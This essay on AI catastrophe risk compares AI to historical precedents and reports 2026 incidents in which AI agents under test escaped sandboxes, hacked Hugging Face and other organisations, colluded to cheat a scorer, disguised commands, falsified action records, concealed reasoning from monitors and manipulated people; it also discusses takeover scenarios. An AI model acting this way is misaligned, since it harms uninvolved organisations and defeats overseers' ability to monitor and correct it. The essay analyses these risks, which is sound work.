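Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, has a different explanation for the warnings. He was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there, and he told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret every event in light of a story they have told for more than ten years. If he is right, their alarm is weak evidence about recent AI, since they would have been alarmed whatever it did. That is a fair reason to give some of the warnings less weight, but Korman's explanation does not fit Geoffrey Hinton. Until shortly before he left Google in 2023, Hinton thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he changed his mind after seeing what the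 new models could do.

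## Animals and peoples displaced by more capable humans

Some people who think no earlier technology is a precedent for AI look instead to what happened to animals and other peoples when more capable humans arrived. Those humans made their own decisions, as an advanced AI might.

### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the comparison "the gorilla problem". In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he says people control other species because of their intelligence. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and Russell asks how gorillas would feel about that now.

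Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, mainly because people hunt them, clear their forests and spread disease. However, the number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga range rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016 because people chose to protect them.

The comparison with gorillas suggests that if AI becomes more intelligent than people, people's future will depend on what AI does, much as gorillas' future depends on what people do. Hinton's question about how often the less intelligent control the more intelligent suggests the same, but neither the comparison nor the question shows that AI would harm anyone.

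Intelligence is also only part of why humans are powerful. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 300,000 years and was a fairly rare animal for most of that time. People came to dominate other species as they grew more numerous and passed on what they had learned. One person alone in a forest is little threat to gorillas. An AI would also need more than intelligence, but it might gain those other advantages quickly, since its copies could share what they learn.

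### The loss of large mammals

More than 178 species of large mammal, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out between about 52,000 and 9,000 BC. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives the losses by genus (a group of closely related species).

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Share lost | Estimated arrival of modern humans |
|---|---|---|---|
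| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% | 40,000–48,000 years ago (Europe) |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% | 12,000–20,000 years ago |
| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% | 8,000–16,000 years ago |
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% | 44,000–65,000 years ago |

Some of these genera survived on other continents. Horses, for example, died out in North America but not in Eurasia.

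The timing of the extinctions suggests that people were responsible. Australia lost most of its large mammals tens of thousands of years before the Americas did, and New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moa, survived until people settled there less than a thousand years ago. Africa may have lost the fewest because its animals evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt to them.

Scientists still disagree about the cause. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 23 per cent mainly blamed humans, 23 per cent mainly blamed climate and 20 per cent blamed both. Most of the rest named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals tended to blame humans, those in journals of ice-age science tended to blame climate, and most archaeology papers favoured neither explanation. These percentages give a paper on one Siberian species the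 same weight as a study of the whole world, so they don't show that the evidence is evenly balanced. Global studies overwhelmingly blamed humans, as did nearly all studies of islands.

Jens-Christian Svenning, who led another large review, argues against climate as the main cause of the extinctions in Aarhus University's *The evidence is mounting*. He says that earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not hit large animals especially hard, and that the recent losses were as heavy where the climate was stable as where it was not. *Destructive by nature?* points out, however, that few archaeological sites contain remains of these animals, and some of the evidence for hunting has weakened. *Australia’s First Peoples* re-examined a cut in the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of butchery, and concluded that somebody had probably made it after the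 bone had fossilised. The timing of the extinctions and their pattern across continents still make humans the more likely main cause, with climate contributing in some places, especially the far north.

Hunters could have wiped out a species without trying to, or even noticing. Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can make a herd shrink. Suppose a herd of 10,000 would grow by 2 per cent a year without hunting, but hunters kill 3 per cent a year, so it shrinks by 1 per cent a year. After 40 years about two thirds of the herd is left, and a hunter who finds fewer animals might blame bad luck. The last animal dies after about 900 years. An AI could harm people in a similar way while pursuing something else, but people, unlike mammoths, can count themselves and look for the cause of a decline.

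### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer comparison because they were human too. They made sophisticated tools and lived through several ice ages in Europe and western Asia. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans reached Europe.

Marco Vidal-Cordasco and two colleagues simulated Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. They estimated how many people each region could feed, then ran the model thousands of times with different numbers of modern humans. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) reports that the Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of the simulations where modern humans remained few, even when the climate changed severely. When modern humans multiplied and spread, the Neanderthals were much more likely to die out.

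In the model, modern humans needed neither better technology nor violence to replace Neanderthals. Neanderthal bands sometimes disappeared from an area when food ran short, and other bands could resettle it later unless modern humans had moved in. Bands that lost contact with others were the most vulnerable. This only shows that competition for food and land could have been enough. Nobody can rerun prehistory to check the model, and its results depend on assumptions about how people moved, bred and competed.

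Ancient DNA gives a mixed picture of how healthy the Neanderthals were beforehand. In March 2026, researchers reported that Europe's late Neanderthals all descended, in the female line, from one group that had survived a harsh period about 65,000 years ago. One of the researchers told Live Science that the resulting lack of diversity might have made extinction more likely (*'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*). In June, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) reported on 27 individuals from Belgium and France and found no sign that harmful mutations had built up over time or that close relatives had been having children together (*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*). The late Neanderthals could therefore have had little genetic diversity without being in genetic decline.

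Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, and most people today carry some of their DNA, so they did not vanish entirely. UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* notes that some scientists therefore prefer the term assimilation. It also reports an estimate that the Neanderthal population was genetically equivalent to only about 2,400 breeding adults, so even small losses could have been serious.

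If the simulation is right, the Neanderthals are a poor example of superior intelligence winning, but their fate is still a warning. Newcomers who were no cleverer could displace them by being more numerous and better connected, and software is very easy to copy and connect. However, the displacement took thousands of years, and there were never many Neanderthals, whereas there are eight billion people today.

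### Cortés and the Aztecs

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, looked for lessons in three European conquests in his 2020 AI Impacts essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He warned that he was not a historian. He tells the story of Hernán Cortés in Mexico roughly as follows.

1. In April 1519 Cortés landed with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000.

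2. On the way there he fought some local groups and allied with others that resented Aztec rule.

3. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took him hostage and ruled the city through him.

4. The expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army.

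5. The city rose against the Spaniards. In mid-1520 they fought their way out at night, with heavy losses.

6. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and launched a wider revolt. Meanwhile, smallpox killed people on all sides.

7. In May 1521 Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The city fell that August.

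The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world even if it starts with few resources, knows little about the place and is internally divided. He thought the Spaniards' technology, strategy and diplomacy were only somewhat better than their opponents'. An AI might therefore not need godlike powers to take over. He imagined people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

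Matthew Barnett replied in a comment that disease explained these conquests much better than technology or cunning. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo first conceded that such takeovers might require a period of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three history books. In his third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized ports around the Indian Ocean without help from any plague, although capturing ports is much easier than ruling an empire.

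Smallpox cannot explain how Cortés captured Moctezuma in November 1519, because it reached Mexico in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés. But his first attempt to rule Tenochtitlán failed, and he conquered the city only after the epidemic had swept through it and killed Moctezuma's successor.

Historians also give the local allies a much larger role. Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, concludes that the conquest was less a Spanish victory than a victory of some Indigenous peoples over others, which the Spaniards exploited. By Kokotajlo's own figures, at most about one in eighty besiegers was Spanish. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) ranks disease and divisions among Indigenous peoples above steel weapons in explaining the outcome. Spanish accounts are unreliable on the conquerors' brilliance because their authors had reason to flatter themselves.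 Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that they presented an exploitative conquest as a just war.

Kokotajlo doubted that he had chosen only the successes, because he thought the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Florida had no great empire or large body of allies for him to take over.

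The conquest of Mexico is therefore weak evidence that slightly superior strategy is enough to conquer the world. It is better evidence that an outsider can exploit existing rivalries, and that allies who find the outsider useful may not foresee how the alliance will end. Companies or governments racing each other might similarly give an AI more power than they would if they trusted one another.

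Many descendants of the conquered people are alive today, and well over a million Mexicans speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Disease and forced labour killed a large part of the population, but the Spaniards had a reason to keep people alive because they wanted workers and taxpayers. A conqueror that did not need human labour would not have that reason.

### Horses and the limits of trade

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, uses the horse to show what can happen when labour loses its value. People had relied on horses for thousands of years, and early industry made them more useful. Railways replaced them on long routes but brought so many more goods and passengers to the stations that demand for short trips by horse rose. Some people warned that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete, but for a long time they were wrong.

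Then cars, lorries and tractors became able to do effectively all the work horses did. Economic growth no longer created new work for horses, because machines could do that too. The United States had more than 25 million horses, ponies and donkeys in 1920 but about 3 million in 1970, according to a graph in Lowenstein's paper, as read by his interviewer.

People did not have to hate horses to stop feeding 25 million of them. They were fond of horses and still keep some as pets, but feeding so many took a lot of land. Around the time of the First World War, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. A farmer who bought a tractor could use that land to grow food for sale instead. Lowenstein argues that an AI with its own goals would face similar incentives to use resources that people need to live.

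Economists might answer with comparative advantage, a principle associated with David Ricardo. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 reports or 100 drawings in an hour, and a person can produce one of either. A drawing takes the AI as long as 10 reports, but takes the person only as long as one. Both the person and the AI's owner therefore gain if the owner trades more than one but fewer than 10 reports for each of the person's drawings.

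This shows that the person can find work, but not that it pays enough to live on. If chips are scarce and an hour of AI time costs $1,000, a drawing uses $10 of AI time, so a person might earn up to $10 an hour. If plentiful chips cut the price to $2, a drawing uses only 2 cents of AI time, and nobody will pay a person more than that. Drawing is still the person's best job, since writing reports would bring in only a fifth of a cent an hour. The principle holds at both prices, but someone who needs $5 an hour for food and rent can't live on 2 cents.

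Cheap AI would lower many prices, so people might need less money. But growing food takes land and energy, and AI companies would compete for these to build and run data centres and power plants. And trade protects the weaker side only if the stronger side pays for what it wants instead of taking it.

Lowenstein thinks competition between AIs would not save people either. Competition between farmers did not save horses, because a farmer who kept them out of affection still had to feed them and earned less than a neighbour who had switched to a tractor.

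Unlike horses, however, people have property and votes. They own the land, the chips and the AI companies, and they could tax the profits to pay everyone an income. The horse is a useful comparison for workers who own nothing. It applies to humanity as a whole only if people have already lost the power to enforce their laws, and it does not show how that would happen.

### Whether AI would behave like a rival species

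People design AI, whereas gorillas did not design humans. People choose how AI is trained and can discard versions they dislike, much as breeders did in turning wolves into dogs. Russell himself thinks better design could solve the gorilla problem. He proposes machines that are uncertain what people want, which he expects to make them easier to control.

A simple calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. If the machine asks first and the owner approves only good plans, the average rises to 6 points, so the machine does better by letting the owner stop it. But if it is certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by asking. It also gains nothing if the owner judges wrongly four times in ten, because asking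 is then worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2 points, the same as acting at once.

Gorillas did not design humans, so people have a real advantage in designing AI, but only if they can tell what they have designed. Developers cannot check a model's goals as easily as breeders could see whether a dog bit people.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun raised another objection, that intelligence does not produce a desire to dominate. They argued that humans want power because they evolved as social animals that competed for status and resources, and AI has no such history. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to seek power for its own sake. But the hunters who may have killed off the last mammoths were trying to get food, not to dominate. An AI could likewise want land, energy or freedom from interference because they help with whatever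 else it is trying to do.

AI also depends on people in a way that humans never depended on gorillas. People mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. This dependence is a strong argument against sudden extinction for now, but the argument would weaken as robots took over those jobs. Dependence also gives less protection against an AI that gained control but kept people working. Cortés relied on his allies for most of his army, yet the Spaniards still subjugated them after the war.

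There may also be many AIs with different aims, and some might defend people against the others. Competition between stronger powers has sometimes protected a weaker one. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent in the nineteenth century partly because it lay between British and French colonies, although it had to give up territory to both powers. Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at cooperating, and points out that the conquistadors won while fighting among themselves. Which case is the better guide depends on whether people would have anything the rival AIs wanted, or could make an attack damaging to the attacker, as Siam could.

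Finally, many animals live alongside humans in large numbers. Rats and sparrows thrive in cities, and there are about 1.5 billion cattle. Some species that people nearly destroyed have also recovered. The European bison survived only in captivity by the end of the 1920s, and thousands now live wild. Leaving out these species and counting only extinct ones, such as mammoths and moa, would affect any numerical estimate of the risk from AI based on past extinctions.

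But a species can be numerous while its members live badly, as the cattle show, and none of these animals has any say in how people treat it. If AI kept people safe and comfortable but permanently took away their power to make important decisions, that would still be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense of the term, even if the population kept growing.

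## The accidents with AI agents in 2026

Gorillas and Neanderthals offer only indirect evidence of how an AI might behave once people could no longer control it. Since the summer of 2026, AI agents under test have provided some direct evidence by breaking into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The break-ins caused no known deaths, and engineers can study what went wrong.

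Bostrom objected to trial and error because people cannot learn from a failure that nobody survives. These failures were small enough to learn from, but the lessons will help prevent a much worse one only if it has similar causes and somebody notices it in time.

### How flying became safer

In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers guessed at the cause and made dozens of changes. Flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up off Italy, killing 21 people.

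Investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split open. A crack had spread from the corner of an opening in the metal skin, where the stress was higher than the designers had calculated. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and rival manufacturers used the findings too.

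Other crashes led to new rules. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created a single federal agency to manage American air traffic. Regulators made airlines carry flight recorders. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated how the risk to passengers fell worldwide.

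| Period | Risk of death each time a passenger boards |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk halved about every nine years.

Accidents do not have this effect by themselves. Boilers had been exploding on American steamboats for more than twenty years when Congress passed its first law about them in 1838. That law was too vague about inspections to achieve much. A stricter law in 1852 required pressure tests and licensed engineers on passenger steamboats, but it did not cover factories. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Massachusetts killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for boilers, and within ten years American engineers had produced a national code.

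Crash investigators also have advantages that AI researchers may lack. An airline can hardly hide the loss of an aircraft. The metal in the next Comet will crack for the same reason as in the last one, and it will crack under the same stresses in a water tank as in flight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards to see what they could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

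The agents got round both restrictions. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident for the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

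The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to tests of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

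Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's security software raised an alarm about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Staff linked the alarm to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

### Incidents at other organisations

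Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all in tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. One model read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort. Another mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third got into unrelated accounts before withdrawing, and the fourth published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

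Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* gives less detail about Google. It mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit with Google's Gemini agents, which could be ordinary misuse by a person. It also cites a Reuters report that Meta's agent Muse had read an employee's private messages. Meta called such cases isolated.

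OpenAI searched its records for other incidents and notified more than 100 organisations. In *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, Zahn reports that four were Australian government bodies and links the case to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme. The agents had gone too far on the organisations' websites during training and testing. This does not mean they took patients' records.

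Some failures turned up in tests designed to look for them. In August a British safety evaluation found that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Hindustan Times reports 19 actions in which agents manipulated people, known as social engineering, to get the results they sought. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them.

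The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Nobody knows how many tasks AI agents carried out in those months, so we can't calculate a rate of incidents per task, as Barnett could when he divided deaths by the number of passengers boarding. The rise might therefore reflect more agents, worse agents, or more reporting after the news about Hugging Face.

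### What companies and governments did

OpenAI paused much of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It also tightened its sandboxes and began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable agents' written reasoning. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain" (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

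Four days after OpenAI published that framework, an agent in a training run got onto the internet again. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

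Amodei called for a slower pace in the same month. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is not binding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The leaders of Finland and Norway had proposed much stricter rules that month, with compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them.

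California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous systems without proper safeguards and misled the public about them. The state wants a court order and financial penalties. OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. Meanwhile, Congress was still debating whether to require independent security audits.

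METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and investigated the July attack with Redwood, has documented 44 incidents at major developers. It proposes that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, which would be closer to aviation's system. The Decoder reports that the proposal would let these researchers run the models involved and analyse the training data. Crash investigators have comparable access to wreckage and flight recorders, but AI companies can still largely decide how much outsiders see.

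### Why a stronger system might fail differently

An optimist can see 2026 as the start of the kind of learning from accidents that made aviation safer. The agents misbehaved in tests, before anyone had put them in charge of a power grid, and the people who could pause their training did so. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that an AI's dangerous misunderstandings would show up in minor jobs first.

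Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reassurance in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers have to develop their methods before an AI can overpower humanity, but that the methods must work after it can, in a situation that no test has reproduced. An AI that is too weak to escape correction may accept it only because it is weak. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

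Engineers learn from lost probes. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. NASA could check later missions for the same kind of mistake, but if people lost control of an AI for good, they would not get another chance to correct the mistake.

By this argument, good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. If an agent deceives its testers while it is weak, people have a reason to distrust stronger agents trained the same way, but if it behaves well, they don't know what it would do when nobody could stop it. People can therefore learn about dangers from the accidents of 2026, but a future year without accidents might make them overconfident.

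That would be especially likely if stronger agents were also better at hiding what they did. Suppose agents seriously misbehave 20 times in one year and developers notice 90 per cent of the cases, or 18. The next year there are 30 cases, but developers notice only half, or 15. Known incidents would fall by a sixth even though the actual number rose by half. Aviation doesn't have this problem, because plane crashes don't become harder to notice as aircraft improve.

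### How long it took to notice

The warning signs in OpenAI's case began on 12 May, when an agent left the first unauthorised note. Late that month, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. About eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with Hugging Face.

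This favours the pessimists, since the agents were not especially secretive and people still missed what they were doing. But OpenAI could have caught them with software it already had, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had not run this software on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That probably overstates what the software could have done at the time, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring.

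The September incident was a better test. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. OpenAI had said in August that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. No court has examined these claims, and OpenAI may not have put this alert in the most severe category. If the complaint is right, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem but still could not reliably stop it quickly.

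Public disclosure was slower. Reuters found that AI companies often revealed incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had publicly reported 27 cases. The more than 80 cases were not necessarily successful attacks. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI was also searching about 50 petabytes of data. A thorough search will turn up old incidents, but late disclosure still delays other developers in learning from them.

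Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only if the agent writes down what is guiding it. In late November, Axios reported that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* attributes the report to more than two dozen sources but does not identify them. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. If the sources are right, the monitoring that OpenAI strengthened after July may work less well on its next models.

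### Whether the fixes worked

As a first repair, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that the agents had misused. But on 8 July, the day the team finished, agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board. As with the Comet, people had resumed operations before they understood the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later understood that models had resorted to forbidden strategies on hard tasks.

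The escape on 20 September came after a much larger set of repairs. OpenAI then ran exercises before resuming training, and its agents found further weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood described several more that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

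These discoveries do not all count against OpenAI. Exercises are supposed to help engineers find faults, much as investigators wanted the Comet to fail in the tank. The September escape was also far less serious than the July attack. The agent reached an outside chatbot, but there is no evidence that it took over anyone's servers.

Some of the danger in July seems to have come from leaving out ordinary precautions. OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test when it used the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. That reduction may still be too small for a group of agents that share discoveries. Even if only 7 agents had joined the attack instead of 700, one of them might still have found a way in and told the others.

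Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents, so developers also have to change how the models behave. Retraining is harder to check than a physical design change such as a rounder window, because it can have side effects that nobody finds by inspecting the model's parameters. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected, without being sure, that this behaviour was a side effect of safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

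### A test score or something broader

METR and Redwood found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them deceive the automatic scorer of their test (Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Early reports, including Fortune (2026), had said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Within four hours the agents had discovered a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

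There is good evidence that pressure to score well started it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents had cheated more and more during an earlier training run and had sometimes been rewarded for it. It now gives more reward to models that stop safely or point out that a task is broken. If impossible tasks and badly designed rewards were the main causes, engineers have specific problems to fix, which favours the optimistic reading.

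Other behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass a test. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports that agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Some collected passwords and access because these might be useful to the group later. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had disguised a command it ran. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people would read the same records.

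Not all the agents went along with this. One read the message board, concluded that the others' activity was "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Another objected to a plan to email the owner of a dataset. This suggests that training had given some agents limits they kept to even under pressure from the others, but too few agents did so to prevent the attack.

Even an AI with a narrow aim could be dangerous if it kept pursuing that aim after people wanted it to stop. These agents gained access and allies and tried to falsify records just to improve a score, much as hunters may have wiped out the mammoths just to get food.

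Cotra thinks that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In August she expected that within another six months agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She argued that they might then corrupt the company's monitoring, influence the training of later models and gradually take control of the company. She feared that the July incident might have been the last clear warning, because agents that focused on deceiving people instead of a scorer could cover their tracks better.

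Cotra presents this as her personal view, and nobody can measure what fraction of the way to a takeover an incident is. She may also be reading too much into one large jump in bad behaviour. But she identifies abilities that evaluators can look for, such as keeping unauthorised agents running after developers try to remove them. If evaluators found only clumsy attempts, they would have some reason to think there was still time to learn from failures. Finding nothing would support the same conclusion only if they could show that the test could have caught a skilled attempt.

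Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a very different conclusion from the attack on his company. In November he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at close to zero. His company depends on developers sharing AI models freely, so he benefits if they see the risk as small. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that his figure is a personal judgement, and that measuring failures like this one can help people build defences but does not show how likely a future catastrophe is.

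## How the choice of precedent changes the estimated risk

Neither Cotra nor Delangue could calculate a risk from the attack. A forecaster who wants something firmer than personal judgement can start from a base rate, but that rate depends on which of many groups of past cases AI is compared with.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a bank wants to know how likely a new restaurant is to close within a year. One in five restaurants in the town closes within a year, but the rate is one in three for those with a first-time owner, and all four previous restaurants in the building closed that quickly. Every figure is correct, and the new restaurant belongs to all three groups. A bank with thousands of records can look for restaurants that match on every point that seems to matter. There are no past cases of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, so a forecaster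 has to pick a broader class, and the estimated risk depends heavily on which one.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried out many reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people. He called the exercise rough and meant its figures as starting points for forecasters to adjust. The table shows the risk each class implies over about fifty years.

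| Class of past cases | What he counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Other species they wiped out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction risks | Estimated chance of extinction from asteroids, biological weapons and so on | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| Past inventions | Extinctions caused by threatening inventions | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Current AI | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to eight billion | 0–0.5% | 0.07% |
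| Product defects | Recalls of, and deaths from, cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Organisations | Share of resources that governments and companies control | 4.7–50% of resources | 20% of resources |

(For current AI, the document gives an upper end of 0.1 per cent, but that is its ten-year figure. Fifty years at the same annual rate gives about 0.5 per cent.)

In one analysis, the estimated chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes of precedent were combined. The highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest.

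A single class can produce almost as wide a range. The 67 per cent in the first row is the share of large-mammal genera that died out after people arrived. But humans belong to one of four living genera of great apes, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the other three caused no extinctions. The average for a great ape genus is therefore about 17 per cent, and for all 72 primate genera it is 0.9 per cent. All three figures use the same extinction data, but the first treats AI as similar to humans in particular, the second to clever apes, and the third to primates in general.

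Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the large mammals, so an AI that worked at their pace would cause roughly no extinctions in its first fifty years. If the damage depended instead on the amount of computation, an AI might do as much damage in fifty years as humanity had done in its whole history. He gave some weight to both assumptions.

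The estimates for known extinction risks are low mainly because asteroids and exploding stars seldom threaten the Earth. Freitas-Groff thought estimates from this class were probably too low for AI, because an AI could pursue a goal, and killing everybody by accident is difficult. He put little trust in the figures for current AI because few incidents had killed anyone and none of the statistical curves he fitted to the deaths passed a goodness-of-fit test.

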